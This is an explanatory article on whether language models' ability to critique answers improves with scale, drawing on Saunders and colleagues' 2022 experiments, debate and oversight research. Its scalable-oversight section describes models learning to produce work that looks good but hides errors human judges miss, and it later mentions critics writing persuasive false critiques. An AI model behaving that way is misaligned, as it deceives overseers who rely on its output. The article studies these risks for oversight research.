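# How the ability of language models to critique changes with scale

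## Critiques, critics and the ways to measure scale

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). This training enables it to write summaries, proofs, code and answers to questions. Many of those answers contain mistakes. A critique is a written statement of a specific flaw in an answer. Researchers train and test language models as critics, which write critiques or judge answers, partly to correct other models and partly to help people judge those models' output. The generator is the model that produced the answer under review. A self-critique is a model's critique of its own output.

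Larger models generally write better answers. It is harder to settle whether they also write better critiques, and whether critiquing improves faster or slower than answering, because studies differ in what they count as a good critique and as a larger model.

### A summary with something missing

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the parts with a short story about a quiet king who gives no orders and does whatever needs doing himself. At the end, the narrator thanks him by name, revealing that he is Steve from the video game Minecraft. The question asks for a summary of the story's setting. The answer places the story in a medieval kingdom and describes the king as good and active, but leaves out the game. The critique reads: "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." Anyone can check this against the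 story's last line and see how to fix the answer. The revised summary places the medieval kingdom inside Minecraft.

A critic could also have returned the single word "flawed". This correct verdict counts as verification, which means deciding whether an answer is correct, with or without naming the flaw. Saunders and colleagues call this discrimination. But a reader who missed the reference to Minecraft would still miss it, and couldn't tell whether the critic had detected it or guessed.

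Suppose the critic had written, "The summary is wrong to call the king active, since he leaves the work to his subjects." This critique is false, because in the story the king does the work himself. But the critic's verdict that the summary is flawed happens to be right, so a test that scores only verdicts would give the critic full marks.

Such tests are common because verdicts are easy to score. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, define critique ability as a capacity to identify flaws. In one of their examples, a shopper buys two packs of four razors at $4 a pack, with one pack free and a $2 coupon. The answer includes the price of both packs and comes to 75 cents a razor. The critique corrects this to 25 cents, because the second pack was free, and ends with the word "incorrect". Luo and colleagues scored only that last word, on the grounds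 that sound reasoning and correct final answers tend to go together. That is plausible on average but weaker for any single verdict, since a guess between two options is right half the time.

Scoring a critique requires a person, or a task with a known answer, to check whether the flaw it describes is real. It also requires answers that have flaws. Saunders and colleagues made their models critique even perfect answers, for which any critique must be false or petty. They therefore also report results for only critiqueable answers, in which a human or a known-answer check finds at least one flaw.

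### Why oversight needs critics that keep pace

Much of the interest in critics comes from scalable oversight, the search for methods of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily evaluate unaided. Developers often train models on human judgments of their output, but people overlook some bugs in a codebase and factual errors in a long essay. A model trained on such judgments may therefore learn to produce work that looks good but contains errors its judges systematically miss. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) states this worry. A critic can help because confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. But critics need to improve as generators do, since better generators make fewer obvious mistakes and the ones that remain are harder to see. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this with a fixed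 critic, Qwen2.5-72B. It rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from a weak generator, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B.

### Parameters, compute, loss and thinking time

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and the "72B" in a model's name means 72 billion of them. Pre-training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into the long first stage of training, on general text. For the standard kind of model, a simple approximation connects the two:

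C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

Within one series of models, parameter count and training compute may rise together. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists eight sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The largest has 175 billion parameters, 1,400 times as many as the smallest, which has 125 million, and its training compute is greater by almost exactly the same factor.

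Across model series, more parameters do not always mean more training compute. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute budget as the older, 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Gopher on 300 billion, and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about 20 tokens per parameter is the most efficient ratio for a fixed training budget, but developers now train many small models on far more than that, because a small model takes less compute to run after training. The parameter counts of these models therefore understate the compute used to train them. Published training figures can also conflict. For Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA, Hoffmann and colleagues give 168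 billion training tokens and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives 674 billion, which implies a fourfold difference in compute for what is nominally the same model.

The five models that Saunders and colleagues compared also differed in pre-training data, so neither parameters nor compute would have been a fair measure of scale. They used fine-tuning loss instead. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later stage of training, in this case on human demonstrations of summaries, critiques and related tasks. The loss measures how badly the model predicts human-written text that it did not train on. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token the human wrote, and its unit is the nat. A loss of 2 nats per token corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the right token, and 1.5 nats to about 22%, so a lower loss means a more capable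 model.

Loss is a sensible way to rank unlike models, but it measures how well a model performs rather than its size or the compute used to train it. A curve of critique quality against loss shows whether critiques improve as the model gets better at its fine-tuning tasks, but not how many parameters or how much compute the improvement required. And since the demonstrations included critiques, loss itself slightly reflects how well the model critiques.

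Test-time compute, the computation a model uses when answering, can matter more than model size. It increases when a model reasons for longer before it answers or generates more samples. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had models mark the individual steps of olympiad-level solutions as right or wrong, and gave each model a score from 0 to 100 that combined errors caught and correct steps accepted. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B scored 59.69 at its low reasoning setting and 70.93 at its high one. The much larger gpt-oss-120B scored 61.46 and 74.64 at the same settings. At equal effort, the larger model scored about two to four points higher, but the smaller model at high effort beat the larger one at low effort by more than nine points.

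Training after the first stage, pre-training, also makes scale harder to measure. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports that until about September 2024 developers typically used a hundred times more compute on pre-training than on all later training. Newer methods, which train models to reason, can reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training, though Epoch AI calls that figure a rough estimate. Epoch AI also asks whether a large model's training should count towards a small model's total if the large model writes training data for the small one.

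Product names are therefore a poor substitute for a size series. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 likely used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, so a chart that treats the version number as a measure of scale would put them in the wrong order. Luo and colleagues included ChatGPT in their charts for reference only, because OpenAI had not disclosed its size and had trained it to follow instructions, unlike the other models in the comparison. For Google's PaLM-2, they had only size labels from XXS to L, which rank the models but don't show how much larger one is than another.

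In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write small programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a task. On a scale from 0 (worthless) to 100 (perfect), GPT-5.1 scored 22.2, GPT-5.5 46.6, GPT-5.6-sol 52.9 and GPT-6-astra 62.1. The models' names don't show how much of the increase came from size, training methods or reasoning. The scores also depend on the harness, the software that manages a model's tool use. When Yin and colleagues replaced their common harness with OpenAI's own, GPT-5.6-sol dropped from 52.9 to 26.2.

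Comparisons are safer within one family of models, with published sizes and similar training, because a difference in training could easily look like an effect of scale in a chart that mixes families. *MMPCBench* (2026) tests whether models that handle both images and text object to flawed inputs without being prompted. Scores differed by less than 10 points between sizes of the same family, and by more than 30 between some families.

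### Why catching every error can be worth nothing

Two rates describe a critic that returns verdicts. The error detection rate is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, and the acceptance rate is the share of correct answers that it accepts. Zhou and colleagues, like many others, call these the true negative rate and the true positive rate; "positive" here means that the answer is correct. Balanced accuracy is their mean:

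balanced accuracy = (error detection rate + acceptance rate) / 2

A critic that rejects every answer detects 100% of errors but accepts 0% of correct answers, so its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, is 50%, the same as random guessing. A critic that accepts every answer also scores 50%. Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, can be misleadingly high. If 85% of the answers in a test are wrong, the critic that rejects every answer is right 85% of the time.

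Critics that reject everything do occur in practice. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6-astra, the top scorer in their main comparison, Yin and colleagues found that between 68 and 75 of its 222 checking programs, depending on the settings, rejected every solution they met, valid or not. Using detection rates alone would also have distorted the ranking of the 19 models. Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini, which came last, rejected 89.5% of invalid solutions, more than the 86.3% rejected by second-placed Claude Opus 4.8. But it accepted only 21.1% of valid solutions, while Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 67.7%. Yin and colleagues therefore rescale balanced accuracy so that 50%, which a critic can get by rejecting everything, becomes 0 and 100% stays 100.

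Weak critics on *Hard2Verify* fail in the opposite way, by accepting nearly everything. Pandit and colleagues therefore report both balanced accuracy and the harmonic mean of the two rates, which falls towards zero when either rate does. On single steps, GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 56.17%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, but a harmonic mean of only 24.66. Together, these imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 14% of the wrong ones.

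### An invented example

Let e be the share of a model's outputs that contain a flaw, and h the share of those flawed outputs in which the critic catches the flaw. The share of all outputs that contain a flaw the critic misses is then e(1 − h). The table shows this share for three imaginary models, each of which critiques its own outputs.

| Imaginary model | Flawed outputs, e | Flaws caught, h | Flawed and unnoticed, e(1 − h) |
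|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Large A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Large B | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.49 |

The values of e are close to real ones. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, human labelers could find flaws in over 85% of the weakest models' outputs and under 70% of the strongest models' outputs. The values of h are invented. The example also assumes that the three critics accept correct answers equally often. Otherwise, a critic that rejected everything would score best, because its h would be 1 and no flaws would go unnoticed.

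A drop in unnoticed errors doesn't prove that critics have improved. Both large models let fewer flawed outputs through than the small one, but B catches a smaller share of flaws than the small model did. It lets fewer through only because there are fewer flaws to catch. With an error rate e of 0.70, the share of flaws caught, h, could fall to about 0.27 before the share of outputs with unnoticed flaws rose back to 0.51.

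The table doesn't show whether the critics got better, because each one faced different answers. B might be a much stronger critic than the small model and still catch a smaller share of flaws, if the flaws in its own outputs are subtler. To find out whether critics improve, an experimenter has to give them all the same answers. If B caught 65% of the flaws in the small model's outputs, where the small model itself catches 40%, B would be the better critic, regardless of how many flaws it caught in its own outputs.

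In the table, h is the right measure of whether critics keep up with harder outputs. A more than keeps up, with h rising from 0.40 to 0.60, but B does not keep up. For oversight, keeping up matters more than success on a fixed set of old answers, because the outputs that need checking come from the newest generator.

It is harder to say whether critics improve faster than generators, even with every number known, because the two abilities have no common scale. From the small model to A, the share of flawed outputs falls by 18% and the share of missed flaws (1 − h) by a third, so the critic seems to have improved more. But the share of flawless outputs doubles, from 0.15 to 0.30, while the share of caught flaws grows by only half, which suggests that the generator improved more.

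## Why critique might improve faster or slower than generation

Most arguments about whether critique or generation improves faster start from how hard each task is. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, but a model needs much the same knowledge to notice a mistake as to avoid it. Difficulty alone also doesn't determine which ability improves faster. If checking is easier, models may master it early and have little left to gain while their answers are still getting better.

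### Checking a solution can be easier than finding it

The standard illustration of how checking can be easier than solving comes from complexity theory. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find, though nobody has proved it.

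Saunders and colleagues used 3-SAT, a classic NP problem, as one of their test tasks. The solver gets a list of clauses such as "a or not-b or c" and must set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. Nine variables have 2⁹ = 512 possible settings, and each further variable doubles the number. Every known method takes exponential time on the hardest cases, but checking a proposed setting takes only one pass through the list. If the setting makes a false, b true and c false, the clause above fails. Naming that clause is a complete critique, which a reader can confirm by looking up three values.

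The critique is this short only because the answer named a specific setting. If the answer had been "no setting works", the obvious way to refute it would be to find one that does, which is the original problem. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives an everyday example, in which two AI systems argue about where someone should go on holiday. The first proposes Alaska. It isn't obvious that anything is wrong with Alaska until the second proposes Bali, so the critic has to generate a better answer.

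The debate then continues. The first system objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A human picks the winner. Irving and colleagues compare such schemes to complexity classes. If people can only demonstrate answers, they can teach a model only what they can do themselves, which corresponds to P. If they judge the model's answers, they reach NP. Adding one round of critique gives the formula

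∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Problems that ask whether there is an answer a human judge would accept, whatever critique another system offers, form a complexity class one level above NP. In an appendix, Saunders and colleagues use this class to argue that critiques are a natural form of help, because the human only has to recognise a valid critique. Training another model to critique the critiques adds a further level. Debates whose length can grow polynomially with the length of the question reach PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

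These complexity arguments concern what the judge can verify. They assume that the human has limited computing power and the models have no limit, so the critic finds any flaw that exists. They do not show whether a real model finds flaws more easily than it writes answers. Irving and colleagues themselves call the arguments "analogies only", and they treat their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, as something to test. Results since then are mixed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes experiments in which debate did not significantly beat asking a weak judge model directly, unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

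### Why the complexity result doesn't predict what a network learns

The distinction between P and NP concerns the hardest cases as problems grow without limit. Test questions have a fixed size, and a computer can try all 512 settings of a nine-variable problem almost instantly. Even when a quick checking procedure exists, training may not produce a network that follows it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Mind the Gap* that only the largest models they tested gained from checking their own solutions to small sudoku puzzles, although checking a sudoku is far simpler than solving one.

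In formal work on language models, whether checking is easier than generating depends on the assumptions. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) proves that for some tasks a program can quickly check whether a string is valid, but generating a valid string is NP-hard. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also finds such gaps, but describes a special case without one, in which each problem has a single approved solution and the verifier rejects any step that departs from it. If the verifier is efficient and only a few steps are possible at each point, a generator can find the solution efficiently by trying every step and keeping the one that passes.

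*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model learned to check solutions it could not generate. The task was to find a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. After training on pairs of right and wrong routes, a one-billion-parameter model could tell them apart almost perfectly on new networks, but it could not generate a single correct route, even for the networks it had trained on. However, the model was trained specifically to check routes, and it produced scores rather than critiques. The experiment also used only one model size, so it can't show which ability improves faster with scale.

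Many tasks don't fit the NP pattern. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, uses "asymmetry of verification" to mean that some tasks, such as Sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Wei also points out that preparation can change the asymmetry, since an answer key makes a hard competition problem trivial to mark, though only for a critic that has the key.

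A check also covers only the property it tests. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) proves, in an idealised model of mathematics, that even a perfect check of validity gives a generator no information about which valid statements are valuable. A critic that is excellent at finding invalid steps could still be unable to tell when a theorem is trivial.

### Would a model that saw the flaw have avoided it?

Because Saunders and colleagues trained each model on both tasks, they expected the critic to know about any mistake that the generator "knows about". One could object that a model that "knows about" a mistake shouldn't have made it.

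A model may catch errors in its own answer because it writes the answer word by word but can critique the whole of it. An early step may look fine until a later one contradicts it. Each answer is also only one sample from the many the model might give. Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time and can always recognise a correct answer. If it writes two independent drafts, at least one will be correct in 1 − 0.4² = 84% of cases, and it can submit that one. Saunders and colleagues note more generally that sampling several answers and rejecting the bad ones can close the gap between judging and generating.

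This reply works less well for models that already review their drafts. A model that checks its reasoning before answering has removed the flaws it could detect, so only the ones it missed remain. Asking it to critique its final answer may then turn up little, even if it is an excellent critic of other models' work.

### Shared knowledge and shared mistakes

For factual questions, critique may be no easier than generation, because both can require knowing the same fact. Someone who doesn't know the capital of a country can't name it or correct a person who names the wrong city. Song and colleagues hypothesise that models have the same limitation on trivia questions, and they found almost no gain when models filtered their own answers to them.

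Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, used invented facts that no model could have seen in earlier training, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, to test the link between answering questions and judging answers. They trained eight open models, of 3 to 14 billion parameters, on paraphrases of these facts, then asked the models both to supply answers and to judge proposed ones. The models consistently learned to judge before they learned to answer. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to answer collapsed, while their ability to judge declined more gradually. A model may therefore know a fact well enough to recognise the answer but not to recall it.

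Judging, the easier ability, usually improved faster than answering early in training and more slowly later, as it neared its ceiling and answering caught up. Davidson and colleagues saw a similar sequence when they tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. When the web had little coverage of a subject, the models could neither answer nor judge. With more coverage they could judge, and with still more they could do both.

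This seems to conflict with the trivia result, probably largely because the two studies used different wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers themselves, while Song and colleagues had each model judge its own, which it had already found plausible. As Davidson and colleagues note, it is much easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than "London".

False beliefs are worse than missing knowledge, because the model may write an error and then confidently approve it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that any large body of training text contains errors and half-truths. A second model trained on similar text may have learned the same ones. False beliefs can even make critique fall behind generation. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version throughout the training text, the models gave the new answer but still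 accepted the old one. As critics, they would have approved an outdated answer that they no longer gave.

### Flaws that are hard to put into words

A model may detect a flaw without being able to say what it is, so Saunders and colleagues expected critique to lag behind verification. People, for example, can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but struggle to explain why a particular cat isn't a dog. Saunders and colleagues were less sure how critique would compare with generation. Someone may know how to smile for a photograph but be unable to explain why another person's smile looks false. On the other hand, it is easier to say what is wrong with a poor plot than to write a good story.

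A model can correctly judge a text to be poor without identifying a flaw in it. For example, it might reject a summary because it recognises the style of a labeler whose summaries are often poor. It would then have no flaw to describe in a critique.

There are two reasons to think the opposite may be true. Writing out a critique may help a model reach a better verdict, as working on paper helps with a long sum. A model trained to write critiques can also sometimes learn to find flaws that a model trained to give verdicts can't. If nobody knows about a type of security hole, people will label code that contains it as safe, and a model trained on those labels will learn to accept it. But if a critic describes the hole, a person can confirm it.

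### What training rewards

Language models train mostly on finished work, such as articles, solutions and code. Written reviews of flawed work are much rarer. Song and colleagues suggest this as a reason for their sudoku result, since the training data probably includes plenty of checked mathematics but few checked sudokus.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) takes the idea further. Its hypothesis is that training models to reproduce expert work gives them an ability to generate that doesn't depend on understanding, and can exceed it. With g for a generation score, u for an understanding score and t for a task, the hypothesis is

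g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

If a person and a model generate equally well, the person should understand better by some margin. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were tested on 13 language datasets, where they wrote responses and also picked the right response from a list. On 10 of the 13, at least one of the models was better than humans at writing responses but worse at picking them. GPT-4 always chose the right summary when the alternatives were obviously unrelated, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

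The hypothesis compares models with people, so a model could be better at picking responses than at writing them and still fit it. Crowd workers judged the writing and often preferred GPT-4's responses for their length and elegance, which may have made its writing seem better than it was. The gap between generation and understanding was often wider for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4, so understanding may have been catching up, but two models of undisclosed size are weak evidence for a trend.

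Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, can favour generation further. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), similarly asks how far an AI can "practice" a task. Easy checking is therefore also a reason that generation could improve faster than critique. If an answer key or software tests can mark answers easily, developers can use them to improve the generator directly, whether or not the model becomes a better critic. Developers could also use the same key to reward correct verdicts, though this would not necessarily reward sound critiques.

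Wei's evidence for the law is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to mark. He also says that hard-to-mark benchmarks rarely become popular, so the sample is biased towards easy-to-mark tasks.

### What each argument predicts

The arguments lead to different expectations about what happens as models improve, and some apply only when a model critiques its own answers.

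| Argument | What should happen as models improve | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking is easier than solving | Critics pull ahead first on tasks with quick checks, and generators catch up later | Models solve such tasks before they can check solutions to them |
| A model that saw the flaw would have avoided it | Self-critique finds little, especially in models that review their drafts, while critiques of other models' answers improve | Models that review their drafts still find many flaws in their final answers |
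| Answering and checking need the same knowledge | On factual questions, the two abilities rise together | One keeps a large lead on well-covered facts |
| False beliefs affect both | Larger critics still accept errors that are common in training text | Critics reliably reject errors they make themselves |
| Some flaws are hard to put into words | Verdicts stay ahead of critiques, most of all on matters of taste | Critiques catch up with verdicts on such tasks |
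| Training favours answers | Generation leads by default, and training on critiques narrows the gap without a larger model | Critique training adds little at a fixed size |

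## The 2022 experiment with human-rated critiques

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tested whether stronger models write more useful critiques by having people judge five models' critiques, not just their verdicts. The critiques improved with scale, even though the stronger models' answers were harder to fault. It is less certain how far this result applies to critique in general, because the trend was less consistent on tasks with known answers and nobody appears to have repeated the size comparison.

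### Summaries of one part of a text

The main task was topic-based summarization, in which a model reads a passage and summarizes one aspect of it, such as a story's setting. Contractors, whom the paper calls labelers, wrote over 6,000 questions and matching summaries for about 2,000 passages. The passages were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, mostly news. Labelers wrote one to eight questions per passage and avoided topics that a reader could cover by searching for a keyword. They usually added a question about something the passage never mentions, for which the right answer is an empty summary.

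Each of these tasks takes a person about ten minutes at most, so labelers could check a critique against the passage. But Saunders and colleagues warn that good results on them might not carry over to tasks that are much harder to check.

Most of the training examples required a model's output, so the researchers collected them in three rounds. In the first round, labelers wrote summaries, and the researchers trained a model on them. In the second, labelers rated that model's summaries from 1 to 7 and wrote critiques, roughly in order of severity. Each critique had to make one specific point. A rating below 7 required at least one critique, and the researchers counted a summary with no critiques as flawless. Labelers usually also rewrote the summary to fix the flaw. In the third round, a model wrote 8 to 16 critiques of each summary, and labelers marked the ones that were valid and helpful.

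The researchers then trained each of the five models on all of these tasks together. The table gives the number of training examples for topic-based summarization.

| Task | What the model sees | What it learns to write | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | Passage and question | A summary | 6,235 |
| Judging an answer | The same, plus an answer | Whether the answer has a flaw (yes or no) | 31,279 |
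| Critiquing | The same, plus an answer | A critique | 15,277 |
| Judging a critique | The same, plus an answer and a critique | Whether the critique is valid and helpful (yes or no) | 41,724 |
| Refining | The same, plus an answer and, half the time, a critique | A better summary | 14,323 |

Examples from an earlier stage of the project, when labelers worked on ordinary summaries and question answering, added another 19,194 critiques to the training set. Training was supervised, so each model learned to predict what the labelers had written. All five models saw the same examples, so the differences between them should come mainly from their pre-training.

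The two yes-or-no tasks also allowed a model to grade its own work. The researchers read off the probabilities that the model gave to each word and computed

score = Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No])

This is the helpfulness score for a critique and the critiqueability score for an answer. A high critiqueability score means the model predicts that the answer has a flaw.

The best of the five models wrote helpful critiques substantially less often than labelers did. It did better than models trained in the style of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions in general. Saunders and colleagues still found those models' critiques surprisingly helpful, given that the models had never trained on this task. Some of the ability to critique therefore came from general training rather than from the thousands of example critiques.

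### Better critiques of harder answers

Stronger models left less to criticise, since labelers found flaws in fewer of their summaries.

Each model then critiqued its own summaries, and labelers marked whether each critique was helpful. Among critiqueable answers, the helpful share rose with scale. It also rose across all answers, which is more surprising, because the critic has nothing valid to say about a flawless answer and the stronger models wrote more of those. Let e again be the share of answers with a flaw, and h the share of those that get a helpful critique. If critiques of flawless answers never count as helpful, then

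helpful share of all critiques = e × h

The product of e and h rose even though e fell from over 0.85 to under 0.70, so h must have grown by more than a fifth (0.85 / 0.70 ≈ 1.21).

To separate the effect of the critic from that of the generator, the researchers also had each model critique the other models' critiqueable summaries. Critiques were helpful more often when the critic was stronger and less often when the summary came from a stronger generator, with the other model held fixed in each comparison.

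Self-critique is the diagonal of this grid. Write h(c, g) for the helpful share when a critic of scale c reviews answers from a generator of scale g. If both have scale s and h changes smoothly, then

d/ds h(s, s) = ∂h/∂c + ∂h/∂g

The first term on the right is the positive effect of a better critic, and the second is the negative effect of harder answers. The helpful share rose along the diagonal, so the positive effect was larger. In the invented example from the first section, these models would resemble Large A, whose improvement as a critic more than offset the added difficulty of its own outputs.

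The training data may have exaggerated the rise. Labelers had mostly critiqued summaries from fairly capable models, so all five critics had trained more on the kind of answer a strong model writes. A weak model therefore had less relevant training for critiquing its own clumsier answers. Saunders and colleagues believe this effect was minimal. The grid partly supports this, because stronger critics also did better when every critic reviewed the same answers.

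### What counted as helpful

Labelers sometimes accepted critiques of very minor flaws as helpful. The paper includes ten randomly chosen samples from its largest model, and the first is a summary of why Mike Pompeo, then the US Secretary of State, wanted a more limited view of human rights. The summary says that he regards property rights and religious freedom as "foremost principals". The model wrote five different critiques of it, all about the spelling of "principals" and none about whether the summary explained Pompeo's reasons. Labelers accepted the three that proposed "principles" and rejected two that suggested adding an "l" or an "a". The model gave the accepted critiques helpfulness scores between 0.58 and 0.73, and the rejected ones about 0.13 and 0.15.

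The comparison of model sizes counted fixing a spelling mistake as a success, just like correcting a serious factual error, so some of the improvement with scale could have come from models learning to make small, safe points. To check that the best critic wasn't just nit-picking, the researchers asked labelers to mark which critiques were clearly and unambiguously helpful. This check doesn't rule out nit-picking, because a trivial critique can also be clearly right.

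Labelers also disagreed with each other. They agreed about 75% of the time when comparing critiques, compared with 50% for guessing, and about as often when comparing answers. Random disagreement doesn't create a trend, although it does make one noisier.

Systematic mistakes are a bigger problem. Labelers missed many flaws when they worked alone. They found something to criticise in 54% of the best model's answers without help, and in 78% when they could see the model's critiques. If the flaws they missed were mostly subtle ones in strong models' answers, those answers would count as flawless, and the strong models' remaining critiqueable answers would be the ones with more obvious flaws. This would make the strong models look better at finding flaws in their own answers than they are.

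Labelers could also have accepted critiques that were wrong but well written. Saunders and colleagues concede that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one. If stronger models write more convincing false critiques, some of the improvement in human ratings would come from persuasiveness rather than accuracy.

### Four tasks with a known answer

The researchers also used four tasks for which a program could check every answer and critique. This removed the labelers' mistakes, but the tasks did not use realistic text.

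| Task | What the model must do | What a valid critique must name |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value |
| 3-SAT | Set variables to true or false so that every clause holds | A clause that fails |
| Alphabetizing | Put a list of words in order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order |
| RACE | Answer two multiple-choice questions about a passage | A question with a wrong answer, and the right answer to it |

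For example, if the answer given for 505,579 + 900,050 were 1,505,629, a valid critique would be that the sixth digit from the right should be 4.

On these tasks, Saunders and colleagues generally saw the same pattern among critiqueable answers, but called the story "less clear". The results for all answers are hard to interpret, because a model that gets 95% of its sums right can write valid critiques of at most 5% of its answers, however good it is at critiquing.

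The four tasks also differ in how often a critic can succeed by guessing. In RACE, the critic picks one of two questions and one of three alternative options for it, so there are only six possible critiques. If one of the two answers is wrong, a random guess is right one time in six. In the addition task, the critic has to pick one of about seven digits and one of nine replacement values, so guessing almost never works.

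Training also differed from the summarization experiment. The researchers first trained each model on 100,000 problems, then trained it to judge 100,000 of its own answers, half of which were wrong, and to critique the 50,000 wrong ones. Models that were better at addition therefore learned from different mistakes than weaker models did. If a model was so accurate that it made too few distinct mistakes, the researchers repeated some. Differences in results between model sizes could therefore reflect the different training sets as well as scale.

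Even a small model can learn to critique if the task is easy enough. In a follow-up, *Bootstrapping models to critique chain-of-thought rationales for n-digit arithmetic problems*, Sherburn, Saunders and Gray used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They gave it sums of one- and two-digit numbers with written workings that each contained exactly one error. In one example, the working for 65 + 62 carries a 1 that should be a 0 and arrives at 137. The model saw three example critiques and wrote its own for many other workings. The researchers kept the critiques that led to the correct answer, trained the model on them and repeated the process. The model learned to critique such workings, and on one-digit problems this method needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer human examples than ordinary training.

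Saunders and colleagues thought that models had only recently become large enough to critique realistic work. The arithmetic result is compatible with that, since two-digit sums are far simpler than summaries. But it means that the size a model needs to be able to critique depends on the task and on the training.

### The paper and its announcement

After describing the mixed results on the four tasks, Saunders and colleagues write that they have "no strong reason to believe positive critique scaling to be a fundamental trend". They had observed an improvement in one series of models, mainly on one task, and did not claim that it would continue or appear elsewhere.

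OpenAI is less cautious in its announcement. It describes "scale improving critique-writing more than summary-writing" and doesn't mention the four tasks with known answers, though it does acknowledge that summarization isn't difficult for people.

The grid of critics and generators shows that the benefit of a better critic was larger than the harm done by harder answers, with both measured as changes in the share of helpful critiques. It doesn't show that critiquing improves faster than summarizing, as the quoted phrase could suggest, because it doesn't measure how much better the summaries became. If the summaries improved greatly but their remaining flaws were no harder to find, the grid would show no change. A caption in the paper comes close to the same overstatement when it describes the ability to self-critique as "improving more rapidly with scale". Comparing the two abilities directly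 requires a common scale, which the paper attempts in a separate set of measurements.

Some early readers welcomed the work as a realistic example of AI helping people to evaluate AI, but wanted larger effects before calling the approach proven. In *OpenAI*, a forum post from the day of the announcement, Jain (2022) found it concerning that models could tell that their answers were wrong without being able to explain why, even at larger scale.

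### Using critiques to improve answers

A model should be able to use a good critique to write a better answer. The researchers tested this by comparing two ways for a model to improve its own summary. In conditional refinement, the model sees the summary and a critique of it, while in direct refinement it sees only the summary. Any benefit of the critique should show up as a difference between the two.

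The procedure relied heavily on the models' own scores. In one version of conditional refinement, a model wrote several critiques and used the one with the best helpfulness score, a method called best-of-N, where N is the number of samples. After rewriting the summary, the model compared the old and new versions by critiqueability score and could keep the original if the rewrite scored worse. The researchers then measured how often the result beat the model's original summary.

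Both kinds of refinement clearly improved the larger models' summaries but did little or nothing for those of the smaller models. When the researchers removed the option of keeping the original summary, small models did exceptionally badly at conditional refinement, and rewriting in response to a critique often made their summaries worse.

A small model could fail in this way because its critiques are poor or because it can't follow a good one. Two other papers studied the ability to follow feedback separately from the ability to critique.

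In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), published two months before the critique paper, models had to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, and only those with 175 billion parameters did so accurately. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) gives success rates for four sizes of GPT-3: 1.2%, 1.7%, 8.2% and, for the largest, 38.5%. The instructions were clear, so the smaller models must have failed to follow them. Small models would therefore have struggled to use even excellent critiques, so the refinement results are weak evidence of how good their critiques were.

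For large models, refining an answer with a critique (conditional refinement) appeared to beat refining it without one (direct refinement) only when the model chose the best of N critiques. With a single unselected critique, conditional refinement did no better than direct refinement. Larger values of N seemed to help, though the results were noisy.

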